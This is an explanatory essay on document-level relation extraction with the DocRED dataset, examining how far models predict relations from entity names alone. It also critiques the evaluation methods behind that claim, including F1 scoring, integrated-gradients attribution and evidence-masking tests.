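# Predicting relations from entity names alone, and what it shows about whether extraction models read documents

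## The task, the DocRED dataset and how answers are scored

Relation extraction is the task of deciding which relation, if any, a text states between two entities, such as a person and a country. It is usually used to turn text into database entries, such as (John Stanistreet, place of birth, Bendigo) from a short biography. Sometimes a reader can guess the entry without reading the text. Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, give the example of a document that mentions "Obama" in one sentence and "the US" in another. Human annotators tend to label this pair "president of" from the names alone, even when nothing in the document supports the label.

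A language model trained on a large body of text is in much the same position as those annotators. Its correct answers may rest on the document, the names, or both, and a score that counts correct answers does not separate these cases. This leaves open how much extraction models depend on names, and whether heavy dependence would mean that they do not read the document. These questions matter most where extraction would be most useful, such as with people nobody has written about before or texts that contradict encyclopaedias.

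### The task

In document-level relation extraction, the model receives a document and a list of the entities in it, e₁ to eₙ, along with each entity's mentions, which are its occurrences in the text under any of its names. For every ordered pair of different entities, subject first and object second, the model must output every relation from a fixed list that the document states between them, or the label NA ("not applicable") if there are none. The order matters because the relation "place of birth" holds from Stanistreet to Bendigo but not from Bendigo to Stanistreet. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2020) state in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling* that a relation holds between two entities if any pair of their mentions expresses it.

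Their example of what the whole document adds is a biography of Stanistreet. Its second sentence says he was born in Bendigo and its last says he died there, so the pair of entities has two labels, place of birth and place of death. A sentence in between, about his election to parliament as the member for Bendigo, names both entities but supports neither label.

Extracting relations from a document is harder than extracting them from a single sentence. Older single-sentence datasets, such as TACRED, supply one sentence with one pair of entities to classify and one relation to find. A document has many pairs, and the model has to find the relevant passage for each. Delaunay, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Document-level Relation Extraction (2016-2023)*, add that the same entity can appear under different names or as a pronoun such as "he", and that some relations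 can be inferred only by combining statements from different sentences. They also note that n entities form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of entities.

### What DocRED contains

Most research on the task uses DocRED, a dataset that Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019) built from the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles. They discarded sections that were short, had fewer than four entities or had fewer than four candidate relations, and had people annotate 5,053 of the rest. These documents average about 200 words and eight sentences. Researchers train models on 3,053 of them, tune and compare models on another 1,000 (the development set), and use the remaining 1,000 for the final test.

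A document has 19.5 entities on average. Places are the largest group, at 30.9%, followed by persons at 18.5%; dates and numbers also count as entities. Each entity has only 1.34 mentions on average, so at least two thirds of them are mentioned just once. Pronouns do not count as mentions. There are 96 relation types, including country, spouse, educated at, creator and publication date. The annotators recorded 56,354 distinct facts.

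Candidate labels came largely from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and annotators removed wrong candidates and added missing ones. They were told to keep a relation only if the document supported it without outside knowledge, and to mark every supporting sentence as evidence.

Yao and colleagues used the evidence to argue that DocRED requires real reading. By their count, 40.7% of the facts can be extracted only by combining several sentences. They also manually examined 3,820 relation instances from 300 documents and judged that 61.1% required some form of reasoning. In 26.6% of all instances, a third entity links the two in question. In 17.6%, the reader must work out that two expressions refer to the same thing, and 16.6% require common sense. The remaining 38.9% follow from a simple pattern in the wording. However, Delaunay and colleagues cite a later analysis in which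 96.1% of instances needed no more than three sentences of evidence.

The 40.7% and the 61.1% measure how the documents support their facts, not whether someone could guess those facts without reading. In one of DocRED's own examples, an article on the Swedish royal orchestra supports the fact (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) in two steps. Its fourth sentence places the Riddarhuset in Stockholm, and its first describes Stockholm as Sweden's capital. A reader who relies on the text alone needs both sentences, but someone who recognises "Riddarhuset" as a Swedish word could guess the fact without either.

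The baseline results give a faint early sign of this. In a test by Yao and colleagues, a model found 51.1% of the recorded facts that a single sentence could support, and 46.6% of those whose evidence lay in several sentences, none of which contained both entities. They took the lower figure as proof that models struggle when evidence spans sentences. But a gap of 4.5 points is small if combining sentences is the main difficulty, and it is roughly what one would expect if much of the prediction came from something other than the evidence. A model that is mediocre at both kinds of fact could also produce this gap.

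### Precision, recall, F1 and Ign F1

A document has an average of 19.5 entities, which gives about 360 ordered pairs, but DocRED records only about twelve or thirteen relations per document. Around 97% of pairs therefore have no recorded relation. A program that answered NA (no relation) for every pair would be right about 97% of the time but would find no relations, so the standard scores don't count correct NA answers.

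Suppose the test documents contain 100 recorded facts, and a model outputs 80 predictions, of which 60 are right. Precision is the share of predictions that are right, 60/80 or 75%. Recall is the share of recorded facts that the model found, 60/100 or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 66.7%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a good F1 by guessing wildly or by answering only the safest cases.

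Some facts appear in both the training and test documents, so a model could get these right by remembering them. Yao and colleagues therefore report a second score, Ign F1, which leaves the shared facts out. Hugging Face's *docred / docred.py*, a user-contributed port of the scoring program, removes correct predictions that repeat a training fact from both the numerator and denominator of precision, but leaves recall unchanged. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) also notes that the official score adjusts only precision. If 20 of the 60 correct predictions above repeat training facts, precision becomes 40/60, or 66.7%, recall remains 60%, and Ign F1 is about 63.2%.

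Yao and colleagues had reason to take this precaution. They trained a recurrent neural network once on the 3,053 annotated documents and once on 101,873 automatically labeled documents, which share many more facts with the development set. F1 hardly changed (50.95% and 51.72%), but Ign F1 fell from 45.12% to 32.05%. Part of that fall comes from how Ign F1 is calculated. It leaves correct answers that repeat training facts out of precision, which lowers the score even when the model found them by careful reading. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how many correct answers repeat training facts, and memory is only one possible reason the model got them right.

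In the annotated data, the fact counts of the three splits add up to 58,606, but only 56,354 facts are distinct, so fewer than one in ten development and test facts can also occur in training. This small overlap is why Ign F1 is only a little below F1 for most models trained on this data.

Ign F1 does not exclude facts a model learned before it was trained on DocRED. Current extraction models start from a language model that has already been through pretraining, which is initial training on large amounts of general text. BERT, the most common starting point in this literature, was pretrained partly on English Wikipedia, the source of DocRED's documents. If a model learned a politician's birthplace during pretraining, and the fact is absent from DocRED's training documents, the answer counts in full toward Ign F1.

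Crowd-workers who were given suggested labels reached 88.0% F1 on 100 test documents. Delaunay and colleagues put the best models of 2023 at around 65%. General-purpose chat models do worse when users only prompt them for the relations. Sun measured between 27% and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the development documents, scored against labels that miss many true facts.

### How a model such as ATLOP reaches a prediction

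ATLOP, introduced by Zhou and colleagues, is perhaps the most popular design for the task and one of the two models Chen and colleagues examined. It puts an asterisk before and after every mention of an entity, then passes the document through a pretrained language model (BERT or its relative RoBERTa). For each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model returns a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. ATLOP represents each mention by the vector at its opening asterisk, then combines the vectors of an entity's mentions into one using a smooth version of the maximum.

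For each pair, ATLOP then builds a second vector out of the context that matters to both entities. The language model already computes attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. ATLOP takes the weights for the subject and for the object and multiplies them, so that only tokens with high weight for both keep a high weight, and averages the token vectors accordingly. For Stanistreet and Bendigo the words with high weights are "born" and "died", while "elected" gets little. The model adds this context vector, after a learned transformation, to each of the two entity vectors, giving z_s for the subject and z_o for the object, and computes a score for every relation r:

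score(r) = z_sᵀ W_r z_o + b_r

W_r and b_r are numbers that the model learns for that relation. It also learns a score for an artificial "threshold" class. The answer for this pair is every relation that scores above the threshold, or NA if none does. With RoBERTa as its base, ATLOP reached 63.40% F1 and 61.39% Ign F1 on the test set in 2020.

The weights in the Stanistreet example suggest that the model read the document, and in that case it may well have. But they only show which words entered the context vector, and the final score also depends on the entity vectors, which already mix each name with its surroundings. Removing the context vector from a BERT version of ATLOP lowered its F1 on the development set by only about one point, from 61.09% to 60.12%. Context could still matter, since the entity vectors contain some of it, so nobody can tell from the design alone how much of a prediction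 comes from the names.

### What a name can carry

The most obvious information in a name is the entity's type. "1971" is a date and "Bendigo" looks like a place. Only a few of the 96 relations can link a person to a date, such as date of birth or date of death. Types help models predict relations. When Yao and colleagues withheld the type labels from their recurrent network, its F1 fell from 50.95% to 48.67%, a larger drop than for any other single feature they removed.

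A model can also use a name to retrieve facts about that entity stored in its parameters during training. The annotators similarly used prior knowledge to infer "president of" from "Obama" and "the US".

A model can also exploit how often an entity appears in a particular relation. If "Sweden" appears in the training documents mostly as the object of the relation "country", a model can learn to answer "country" whenever Sweden is the object, regardless of the subject. Ign F1 does not correct for this, because the habit produces correct answers about subjects that never occurred in training.

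Changing the name separates these kinds of information. Replacing "Obama" with an invented but ordinary personal name preserves the type but removes the stored facts and the training frequencies.

To find out how much names contribute, researchers withhold part of the input. A name-only input contains the names of the two entities but not the context, which is all the other text in the document. For the biography above, it would be little more than "John Stanistreet" and "Bendigo". Chen and colleagues found that models still reach 53% F1 on this input, about 85% of their normal score. A context-only input keeps the text but replaces the entity names with a neutral symbol, so the input shows that somebody was born somewhere but not who or where. The scores on the two inputs need not add up to the score on the full document, because some information is present in both. For example, the words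 "was born in" show that the entities are a person and a place about as well as the names do.

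## The experiment in which names alone gave 53% F1

Chen and colleagues presented the 53% result in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It came from a larger test of how many words of a document a model needs in order to predict a relation correctly. They call this the model's reasoning scope. They ranked the words of a document by their contribution to a prediction, then gave the model only the two entity names and the K highest-ranked words. The 53% score is the result at K = 0, where the model gets only the names.

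Chen and colleagues chose two models, ATLOP and DocuNet, to represent the main families of design. DocuNet arranges all the entity pairs of a document in a grid and processes the grid roughly as an image model processes pixels. Given the full documents of the development set, which they call the validation set, ATLOP scored 61.09% F1 with BERT as its base and 63.18% with RoBERTa. DocuNet scored 63.91%.

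### Ranking words with integrated gradients

The ranking came from integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017. It compares the model's output on the real input with its output on an empty reference input, and divides the difference among the words. Chen and colleagues used a sequence of all-zero word vectors as the reference. For the i-th number in the input, the score is

g_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

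x is the real input, x′ is the reference, and F is the model's output for one relation between one pair of entities. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the reference into the document. At each point, the derivative measures how strongly the output changes with a small change in x_i. The integral averages these derivatives, and multiplying the average by x_i − x′_i gives the amount of output attributed to x_i. A word's vector has hundreds of numbers, so a program must combine their scores, usually by adding them, into one score for the word.

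The method averages the derivative over a path because the derivative at the document can be misleading. When a model already gives its answer a very high probability, a small change in any word barely changes the output, even if that word is the reason the probability is high. Averaging over the whole path avoids this problem, and the scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Suppose a model takes only two numbers, 2 for a name and 3 for a verb, and outputs their product, 6. With zeros as the reference, the derivative for the name is 3α, which averages 1.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the name gets a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The verb also gets 3. The scores add up to 6, but either number without the other gives an output of 0. A high score for a name therefore doesn't mean that the name alone is enough for the prediction. Testing that requires removing the other words and running the model again.

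Sanyal and Ren (2021) objected to using this method on text. The points along a straight line between a zero vector and the vector for "Bendigo" do not correspond to any words, so the model's responses there may be weak evidence of how it handles language. They proposed a path that stays close to real words, and reported better explanations on sentiment classification. If they are right, Chen and colleagues may have ranked some words wrongly. The objection does not apply to the name-only score, which uses no ranking.

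### The "A X B" template and its results

Chen and colleagues put the selected words into the template "A X B", where A and B are the names of the two entities and X is the K highest-ranked words for the relation between them, in the order they appear in the document. For the biography in the previous section, an input with one added word might be "John Stanistreet born Bendigo". With no added words, it would be "John Stanistreet Bendigo".

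With only the entity names as input, F1 on the validation set was 53%, which Chen and colleagues describe as about 85% of the models' original performance. They don't give separate figures for each model, but if every model scored 53%, that would be 87% of the full-document score for ATLOP with BERT, 84% for ATLOP with RoBERTa and 83% for DocuNet. Adding the highest-ranked words lowered F1. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models reason in a "strikingly narrow scope".

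The drop is surprising because these words had supposedly contributed most to the prediction. Chen and colleagues connect it with word position. BERT and RoBERTa add information to each word's vector about its place in the input. The attribution scores were much higher at some positions than at others, although the words that human annotators had marked as evidence were spread almost evenly. In the template, a word from the middle of the document moves to the third or fourth place and loses whatever its old position contributed.

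The words themselves may also be a cause. Chen and colleagues found many full stops and parts of entity names among the five highest-ranked words for ATLOP's predictions. An input like "John Stanistreet . . Bendigo" holds no more information than the names, and it looks even less like the text the model learned from. Even a useful word such as "born" appears without the grammar that connects it to a person and a place. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

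The test also does not establish the conclusion about scope. Chen and colleagues call X necessary if the model predicts the right relation from "A X B", but a correct prediction shows only that the names and X were sufficient. Suppose a document states that Obama is president of the US, and a model can infer the relation from either that statement or the two names. The model would pass the name-only test even if it normally relied on the statement. To show that the statement is unnecessary, one would have to remove it from the full document and check whether the model still predicts the right relation.

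The 85% is also a ratio of two overall scores, not the share of its original correct answers that the model gave again. Some answers that were right with the document may have become wrong without it, and others may have become right. Chen and colleagues do not report how far the two sets of answers overlap.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper attributes the 53% to "models" in general. *DocRED-HWE*, a copy of the paper's code that 12Jack21 published on GitHub, includes instructions for building the shortened inputs from a trained ATLOP model, in either the BERT or the RoBERTa version. For DocuNet, the copy has only a notebook that evaluates it under two of the paper's other tests. The 53% is therefore probably a result for ATLOP, and it is unclear whether DocuNet was ever tested on the name-only input.

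Chen and colleagues do not mention training a model on shortened inputs. The instructions start with an ATLOP model already trained in the usual way, and the remaining steps are ranking the words, generating the inputs and evaluating, with no retraining. So the model was very probably first given a bare pair of names during the test.

The most important omission is whether the name-only test included unrelated pairs, those for which DocRED records no relation. Neither the paper nor the instructions specify this, and the appendix contains only lists of annotation errors in DocRED and an example of the paper's attacks on evidence words. There is some reason to suspect that the test left out unrelated pairs. X is defined by the relation between A and B, and according to the instructions the program ranks words for a "specific relation fact", which an unrelated pair doesn't have. But a name-only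 input needs no ranking, so Chen and colleagues could have made one for every pair.

They also do not report separate precision and recall, the number of pairs tested, or which name the template used for entities with several names.

### Why it matters which pairs count

The ordinary test covers every pair of entities in the document. If a model predicts a relation for an unrelated pair, the scoring program that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2021) released with *ATLOP* counts it as a false positive, which lowers the model's precision.

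Most entity pairs are unrelated, so a model has many chances to produce false positives. *Discriminative Reasoning for Document-level Relation Extraction* (Xu, Chen and Zhao, 2021) counts 396,790 ordered pairs in the validation set, of which 12,332 are related. The count of related pairs is slightly too high, because Yao and colleagues give 12,332 as the number of recorded relation instances, and one pair can have more than one relation. The difference is too small to matter here, so the following illustration treats each instance as one pair.

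Suppose a name-only model makes 10,277 predictions about related pairs and gets 6,166 right. These numbers are invented to give a score near 53%. The table keeps those predictions fixed and changes only how often the model predicts a relation among the 384,458 unrelated pairs.

| Illustration: unrelated pairs | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left out of the test | 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
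| Included, false alarms on 1% | 3,845 | 43.7% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| Included, false alarms on 3% | 11,534 | 28.3% | 50.0% | 36.1% |

Against a full-document score of 62%, the same answers about related pairs could thus amount to 88%, 75% or 58% of the original performance.

A false-alarm rate of 3% is much higher than that of a model that reads the document. For example, a model with 62% precision and recall predicts 12,332 relations and gets 4,686 of them wrong. Even if every error were a false alarm on an unrelated pair, its rate would be only 1.2%. By the same calculation, a name-only model with 53% precision and recall over all pairs would have a rate of at most 1.5%.

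An F1 of 53% would be impressive for a model without the text. If a document mentions three people and five dates, the names suggest that some person might have been born on some date, but the model can't match people to dates from the names alone unless it has stored facts about them. If the 53% covers all pairs, the names (or the model's stored knowledge about them) reveal a good deal about which entities are related. If it covers only related pairs, the model was given that information in advance.

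In *Document-Level Relation Extraction via Pair-Aware and Entity-Enhanced Representation Learning*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave ATLOP an extra input for each entity pair, 1 if the pair was related and 0 if it was not. With the full document and this hint, F1 on the validation set rose to 93.50%, which is 32.2 points above the normal result. ATLOP is fairly good at choosing the right relation when it has the hint, so most of its normal errors come from deciding which pairs are related.

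Researchers have known about this difficulty since DocRED was released. Wang, Focke and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-tune Bert for DocRED with Two-step Process*, split the task into detecting whether a pair is related and then naming the relation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) still list the large number of unrelated pairs as an important problem in extraction with large language models.

If the name-only test did leave out unrelated pairs, the 85% figure compares scores on two different tasks. A fair comparison would use the full-document score on the same related pairs, which Chen and colleagues do not report. The model with 62% precision and recall allows a rough estimate of that score. If all of its wrong predictions were on unrelated pairs, leaving those pairs out would raise its precision to 100% and its F1 to 76.5%. The name-only score would then be 69% of the full-document score.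 If some of the wrong predictions were on related pairs, the share would lie between 69% and 85%. Names would still account for a large part of the performance, but the part that depends on the text could be as high as 31%, about twice the 15% left by the published ratio.

### Retrained and unretrained tests

"The model received only the names" can describe two different experiments. In a retrained test, researchers reduce the training documents to pairs of names too, then train a new model on those pairs and test it on names. The new model can learn every regularity that links names to relations, so its score measures how well names alone predict the benchmark's relations. The score is little evidence of how a model trained on full documents reaches its answers, because that is a different model.

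Chen and colleagues almost certainly took a model trained on documents and, without retraining it, gave it only two names. This tests the model whose behavior is in question, but on input unlike anything in its training. The model may do badly for that reason alone, in which case its score understates what the names could reveal. A model retrained on names alone would probably score higher than 53% on the same pairs.

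Testing a model on names alone, without retraining it, can also make it look more dependent on names than it is. With the text removed, the model can use only the names, so its answers don't show how it weighs names against text when it has both.

Chen and colleagues cite precedents for both kinds of test. Poliak and colleagues (2018) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but gave them only the second sentence. Mudrakarta and colleagues (2018) took a trained model that answers questions about images and, without retraining it, deleted every word of each question except "color". The model's accuracy fell by half.

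*Document-Level Relation Extraction with Sentences Importance Estimation and Focusing* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how sensitive extraction models can be to missing text. In a document about the band Rage Against the Machine, the first sentence introduces the band, the second names Brad Wilk as the drummer, and the third describes the band's record deal. Given the whole document, GAIN, a graph-based model, correctly predicted that Wilk is a member of the band. When Xu and colleagues removed the third sentence, which is irrelevant to his membership, GAIN no longer made that prediction.

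If removing an irrelevant sentence can change an answer, a change after removing nearly the whole document is hard to interpret. This is especially true of the drop in F1 when Chen and colleagues added words to the template. The odd form of the input may have kept the model from using those words, even if it used them well in the document.

Xu and colleagues also reduced this sensitivity by training models to give the same prediction with and without a sentence that appeared irrelevant. This training also raised GAIN's test F1 with BERT from 61.24% to 62.29%. A similar step before the "A X B" test would have made the shortened inputs less unfamiliar to the model, though a list of disconnected words is a much bigger change than a missing sentence.

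### Missing controls

The experiment could include a retrained name-only model and a type-only baseline, in which the model receives "person" and "place" instead of "John Stanistreet" and "Bendigo". Without the type-only baseline, we can't tell how much of the 53% depends on the specific entities rather than their types. Types could account for much of the score if the test covered only related pairs. For a person and a date, a model that always chose the more common of birth and death would often be right. Types would help much less over all pairs, because most combinations of a person and a date in a document are unrelated.

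The effect of the added words needs controls too. Chen and colleagues could have filled X with random words from the same document. If these lowered F1 as much as the highest-ranked words did, the likely cause would be the strange input, and the drop would be little evidence about the ranking.

They could also have filled X with the words that people rely on. Their annotators had already marked 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 facts in 699 validation documents, which they used in other tests of the same models. That is fewer than four words per fact, short enough for the template. An input such as "John Stanistreet born Bendigo" would have shown whether ATLOP can use the right words in this form. If F1 had risen above 53%, the problem would have been the words that integrated gradients selected. If it had fallen, the template would have been the most likely cause, and the drop could not have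 counted as evidence that ATLOP ignores the text of a normal document.

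## The view that models do not read the documents

Chen and colleagues treat the 53% score for names alone as one sign of a general failure. In their view, a model understands a document only if it reaches its answer through the rationale, meaning the words that would convince a human reader. Otherwise, even a right answer depends on a pattern that happens to hold in the training data, and the model will fail wherever that pattern doesn't hold.

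Suppose a model has learned that things with Swedish names are in Sweden. It will predict (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) without the two sentences that support this fact, and DocRED will score the prediction as correct. The model will make the same prediction, wrongly, for an article about a Chicago restaurant called Riddarhuset whose owner comes from Sweden. DocRED is unlikely to reveal this problem because its test documents come from the same source as its training documents and mostly follow the same patterns.

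Models that extract relations from single sentences have a similar problem. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, collected real sentences to test for shortcuts that models learn from the TACRED dataset. Four leading models had learned such shortcuts, which failed on the new sentences. A model that treated the task as question answering scored lower on TACRED but did much better on the new sentences.

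### Evidence marked word by word

To test whether models use the rationale, Chen and colleagues needed to know which words it contained, but DocRED marks only the supporting sentences. One of its documents reports that the gymnast Věra Čáslavská and a teammate led the Czech women's team to several silver medals and established "their nation" as the main rival of the Soviet team. A model correctly predicted that Čáslavská is a Czech citizen. The words with the highest attributions included her name, "and" and "1960", while the annotators had relied on "their nation". Her name and "their nation" are in the same sentence, so the model and the annotators would have appeared to agree if only sentences had been compared.

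Chen and colleagues therefore had annotators mark every word they relied on. The resulting dataset, DocRED-HWE (for "human-annotated word-level evidence"), contains 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 facts, or about 3.8 per fact. At least 45.1% of the facts require more than one sentence. The annotators also marked 1,521 pronouns that refer to entities, which are unmarked in DocRED.

A document may support the same fact in several places, and an annotator who finds one can easily overlook the others. To catch these, Chen and colleagues had the next annotator try to infer the relation from the document with the marked words masked. If that was still possible, the annotator marked more words, and the document went to another annotator until nobody had anything to add. Masking the evidence words should therefore leave a document that no longer supports the fact, at least for a reader who can set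 aside what they already know about Obama and the US.

### Masked evidence, opposites and synonyms

Chen and colleagues then edited the evidence words and checked whether six trained models changed their predictions. The models were DocuNet, the two versions of ATLOP, SSAN, EIDER and KD. SSAN receives extra information about how mentions are connected, EIDER also selects evidence sentences and predicts from them, and KD was also trained on DocRED's automatically labeled documents.

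One edit masked all the evidence words for a fact. Another reversed the meaning of a single evidence word, either by adding "not" after a form of "be" or by substituting an antonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. The last replaced a single evidence word with a synonym. Chen and colleagues reversed words for 2,002 facts and used synonyms for 5,321, and they made both edits only to facts that the document supports in just one way. The table shows what percentage of each model's positive predictions (those that assert a relation) changed.

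| Model | All evidence masked | One word reversed | One synonym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 20.6% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| DocuNet | 16.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| EIDER | 14.6% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| SSAN | 14.5% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| KD | 11.3% | 4.5% | 1.3% |

A model that relied on the rationale would change nearly all its predictions in the first two columns and none in the third. But masking the evidence made the models withdraw only 11% to 20% of their predictions, and reversing a word left more than 90% unchanged. Chen and colleagues also attribute the stability under synonyms to the models hardly using the evidence words.

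These results are better evidence than the name-only score, because the models received the rest of the document. They show that the models can make most of their predictions without the evidence words. As with the name-only test, they don't show that the models ignore the text when they have it, because the names may support the same answer. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with a film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" doesn't change the prediction, even for a model that uses the word, because the second sentence is enough to support it.

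Redundancy can't explain the results for reversed words so easily, because there the text contradicts the answer. A model that gave the text much weight should at least be less confident. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a sentence dates the start of World War II to September 1, 1939. When they masked "starting at", the model correctly stopped predicting the relation "start time", but when they changed the words to "ending at", it still predicted "start time". This is the best evidence for their view, provided that the edits really cancel the facts.

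### Whether the edits cancel the facts

Replacing a word with its antonym often doesn't cancel a relation. WordNet lists "husband" as the antonym of "wife", but swapping the two words leaves a couple married. If an article stated that Stockholm is not the capital of Sweden, a building in Stockholm would still be in Sweden. Chen and colleagues replaced the first suitable word in the evidence, which need not be the word that expresses the relation. They argue that the edit must change the label because the fact has only one line of support, but they don't report having people reread the edited documents. Without that check, nobody knows how many of the unchanged predictions were mistakes.

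An edit can also produce a text that a sensible reader would distrust. The World War II sentence later mentions the liberation of Paris, so a war "ending at" 1939 looks like a mistake. A reader who corrected it would give the same answer as the model. This isn't a failure to read, though it may be the wrong behavior for an extraction system, which should report what the text states.

Larger changes to the text have a larger effect. In *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents*, Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to classify the relation between two expressions in a sentence. They then gave it only the two expressions and added words until it confidently gave the same answer as for the whole sentence. Often it needed no added words, whereas two human annotators usually needed some context. Klöser and colleagues next had ChatGPT rewrite the text around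 the two expressions to state a different relation. RoBERTa's prediction changed in 41% of 120 rewritten sentences where it had classified the relation from the expressions alone, and in 84% of sentences where it had needed context.

The 41% supports Chen and colleagues, since all of those predictions should have changed. But it is more than four times the highest figure for reversed words in the DocRED test, and the 84% shows a model that usually follows the text. The comparison is loose, because Klöser and colleagues used single sentences in which every pair had a relation, and their expressions included words like "he" and "wife", about which a model can't have stored biographical facts. Each group also had only twelve pairs of expressions.

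Recent systems that answer questions from evidence respond to such changes more often than the DocRED models, though not reliably. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reports 2026 experiments in which a trained language agent kept its answer after 92.2% of paraphrases and responded correctly to 69.4% of edits that changed or removed what the evidence supported. In one case, the edited text named a museum's founder but no longer gave her birthplace, and the agent said the birthplace was missing instead of naming a city.

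A model that keeps its prediction after masking may still have read the document, because it can use the surrounding words to guess what was masked. BERT and RoBERTa learned language by filling in masked words, and if a sentence about Stanistreet has a gap just before "in Bendigo in 1913", the rest of the sentence suggests "born". The human annotators could guess too, and the checking rule should have caught the easiest cases, but a model trained on billions of gaps may need fewer clues. Replacing the statement with an unrelated one of the same length would leave no gap to fill.

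Masked text is also unfamiliar to a model trained on complete documents. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to such input depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers used to start its training. They added copies of each text with most of the words removed to the training data, which raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, likewise include masks in training so that masked text is no longer unfamiliar.

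Chen and colleagues tested models without this preparation, but unfamiliar input seems unlikely to explain their result. Unfamiliar text usually disrupts predictions, and surprisingly few of them changed in these tests.

The synonym column serves as a control, because any edit can change a few of a model's answers. The effect of meaning is therefore the rate of changed answers after a reversal minus the rate after a synonym. All six models changed their answers more often after a reversal, by 3 to 7 points, though these figures are rough because the two edits covered different sets of facts. The models do respond to some of what the evidence words mean, but far less than they should if most of the reversals were valid.

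### High scores for names and full stops

Chen and colleagues also rely on the high attributions of names and full stops. They explain the high attributions of full stops by frequency. Words and marks such as "the" and "." occur in almost every passage, so during pretraining a language model can come to associate them with nearly anything, including the words that express relations. They present this explanation as a proof, but it consists of a causal diagram and an argument, and they did not test it by changing the pretraining text.

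These high scores could also occur in a model that does read the document. A full stop shows where one statement ends and the next begins, which matters to any reader. Chen and colleagues excuse high scores for the special symbols that mark the boundaries of the input, because earlier research found that models direct attention to them when there is nothing useful to attend to. Full stops may have the same function. A high score for the names is even weaker evidence against reading, since a model has to identify which two entities to relate.

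The ranking may be wrong. Chen and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly for its "verified simplicity and faithfulness". Faithfulness means that the scores reflect what the model uses. Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested this on eight datasets by masking the highest-ranked words, retraining the model and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. They found that faithfulness varied with both the task and the model. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a simple gradient, and its results rarely justified the extra computation.

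In tests by Hase and colleagues, integrated gradients did worse than a search that tried many random selections of words and kept the best. On a fact-checking dataset, keeping only the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BERT's confidence in its original answer by 9.7 points on average. Keeping only the words found by the random search raised it by 1.5 points. The search had an advantage because it optimized the same quantity that Hase and colleagues measured, but its success shows that much better selections existed.

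### Mean average precision and its ceiling

To put a number on the distance between models and people, Chen and colleagues borrowed a measure from the evaluation of recommender systems. They treat the human evidence words as the items a user wants and the model's highest-ranked words as its recommendations. For T facts and the K highest-ranked words, mean average precision is

MAP(K) = (1/T) Σₜ (1/K) Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ Pₜ(i) × 1ₜ(i)

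1ₜ(i) is 1 if the i-th word in the ranking for fact t is a human evidence word, and 0 otherwise. Pₜ(i) is the share of evidence words among the first i words. If the second and fifth words are evidence and K is 10, the sum is 1/2 + 2/5 = 0.9, and dividing by K gives 9%.

All the models Chen and colleagues measured scored below 10%. They say this is far below the usual level for recommender systems and conclude that existing models "fail to understand the documents as humans do".

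The formula makes low scores inevitable for large K. A fact has about 3.8 evidence words on average. If a fact has four and a model ranks them all first, which is the best possible result, each contributes 1 to the sum and the score is 4/K. That is 40% at K = 10, 8% at K = 50 and 4% at K = 100. At the average of 3.8, even a perfect ranking scores below 10% once K exceeds 38. Average precision normally divides by the number of relevant items instead of K, which would give a perfect ranking 100%. The comparison with recommender systems is also unsound, because the highest possible score depends on how many relevant items there are.

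The names lower the scores further. In the Čáslavská example, the human evidence does not include her name. If a model ranks the two entity names in the first four places and all four evidence words in the next four, its score at K = 10 is only 14.6%.

Low scores are informative when K is small. With K = 1, the measure is the share of facts for which the highest-ranked word is evidence. A perfect model would score 100%, so a score below 10% is very low, but the ranking method could be at fault as much as the model. *Jevidence* (2026) uses agreement with human evidence to compare attribution methods, assuming that a better method will agree more. Chen and colleagues use this agreement to compare models, which makes sense only if the attribution method is equally reliable for all of them.

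Since the ceiling at a given K is the same for every model, the measure can still rank them. ATLOP with BERT came first, followed by ATLOP with RoBERTa and DocuNet, and KD and SSAN were roughly level at the bottom. Chen and colleagues could not apply gradient-based attribution to EIDER. They note that models with higher scores also changed more predictions when the evidence was masked, and infer that the measure identifies the models that understand more.

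The synonym test casts doubt on this. The six models rank in exactly the same order as under masking, with ATLOP with BERT changing the most predictions and KD the fewest, even though a synonym should not change any predictions. The ranking may therefore reflect how easily any edit changes a model's predictions. ATLOP with BERT, supposedly the best at understanding, also has the smallest difference between its responses to reversals and to synonyms.

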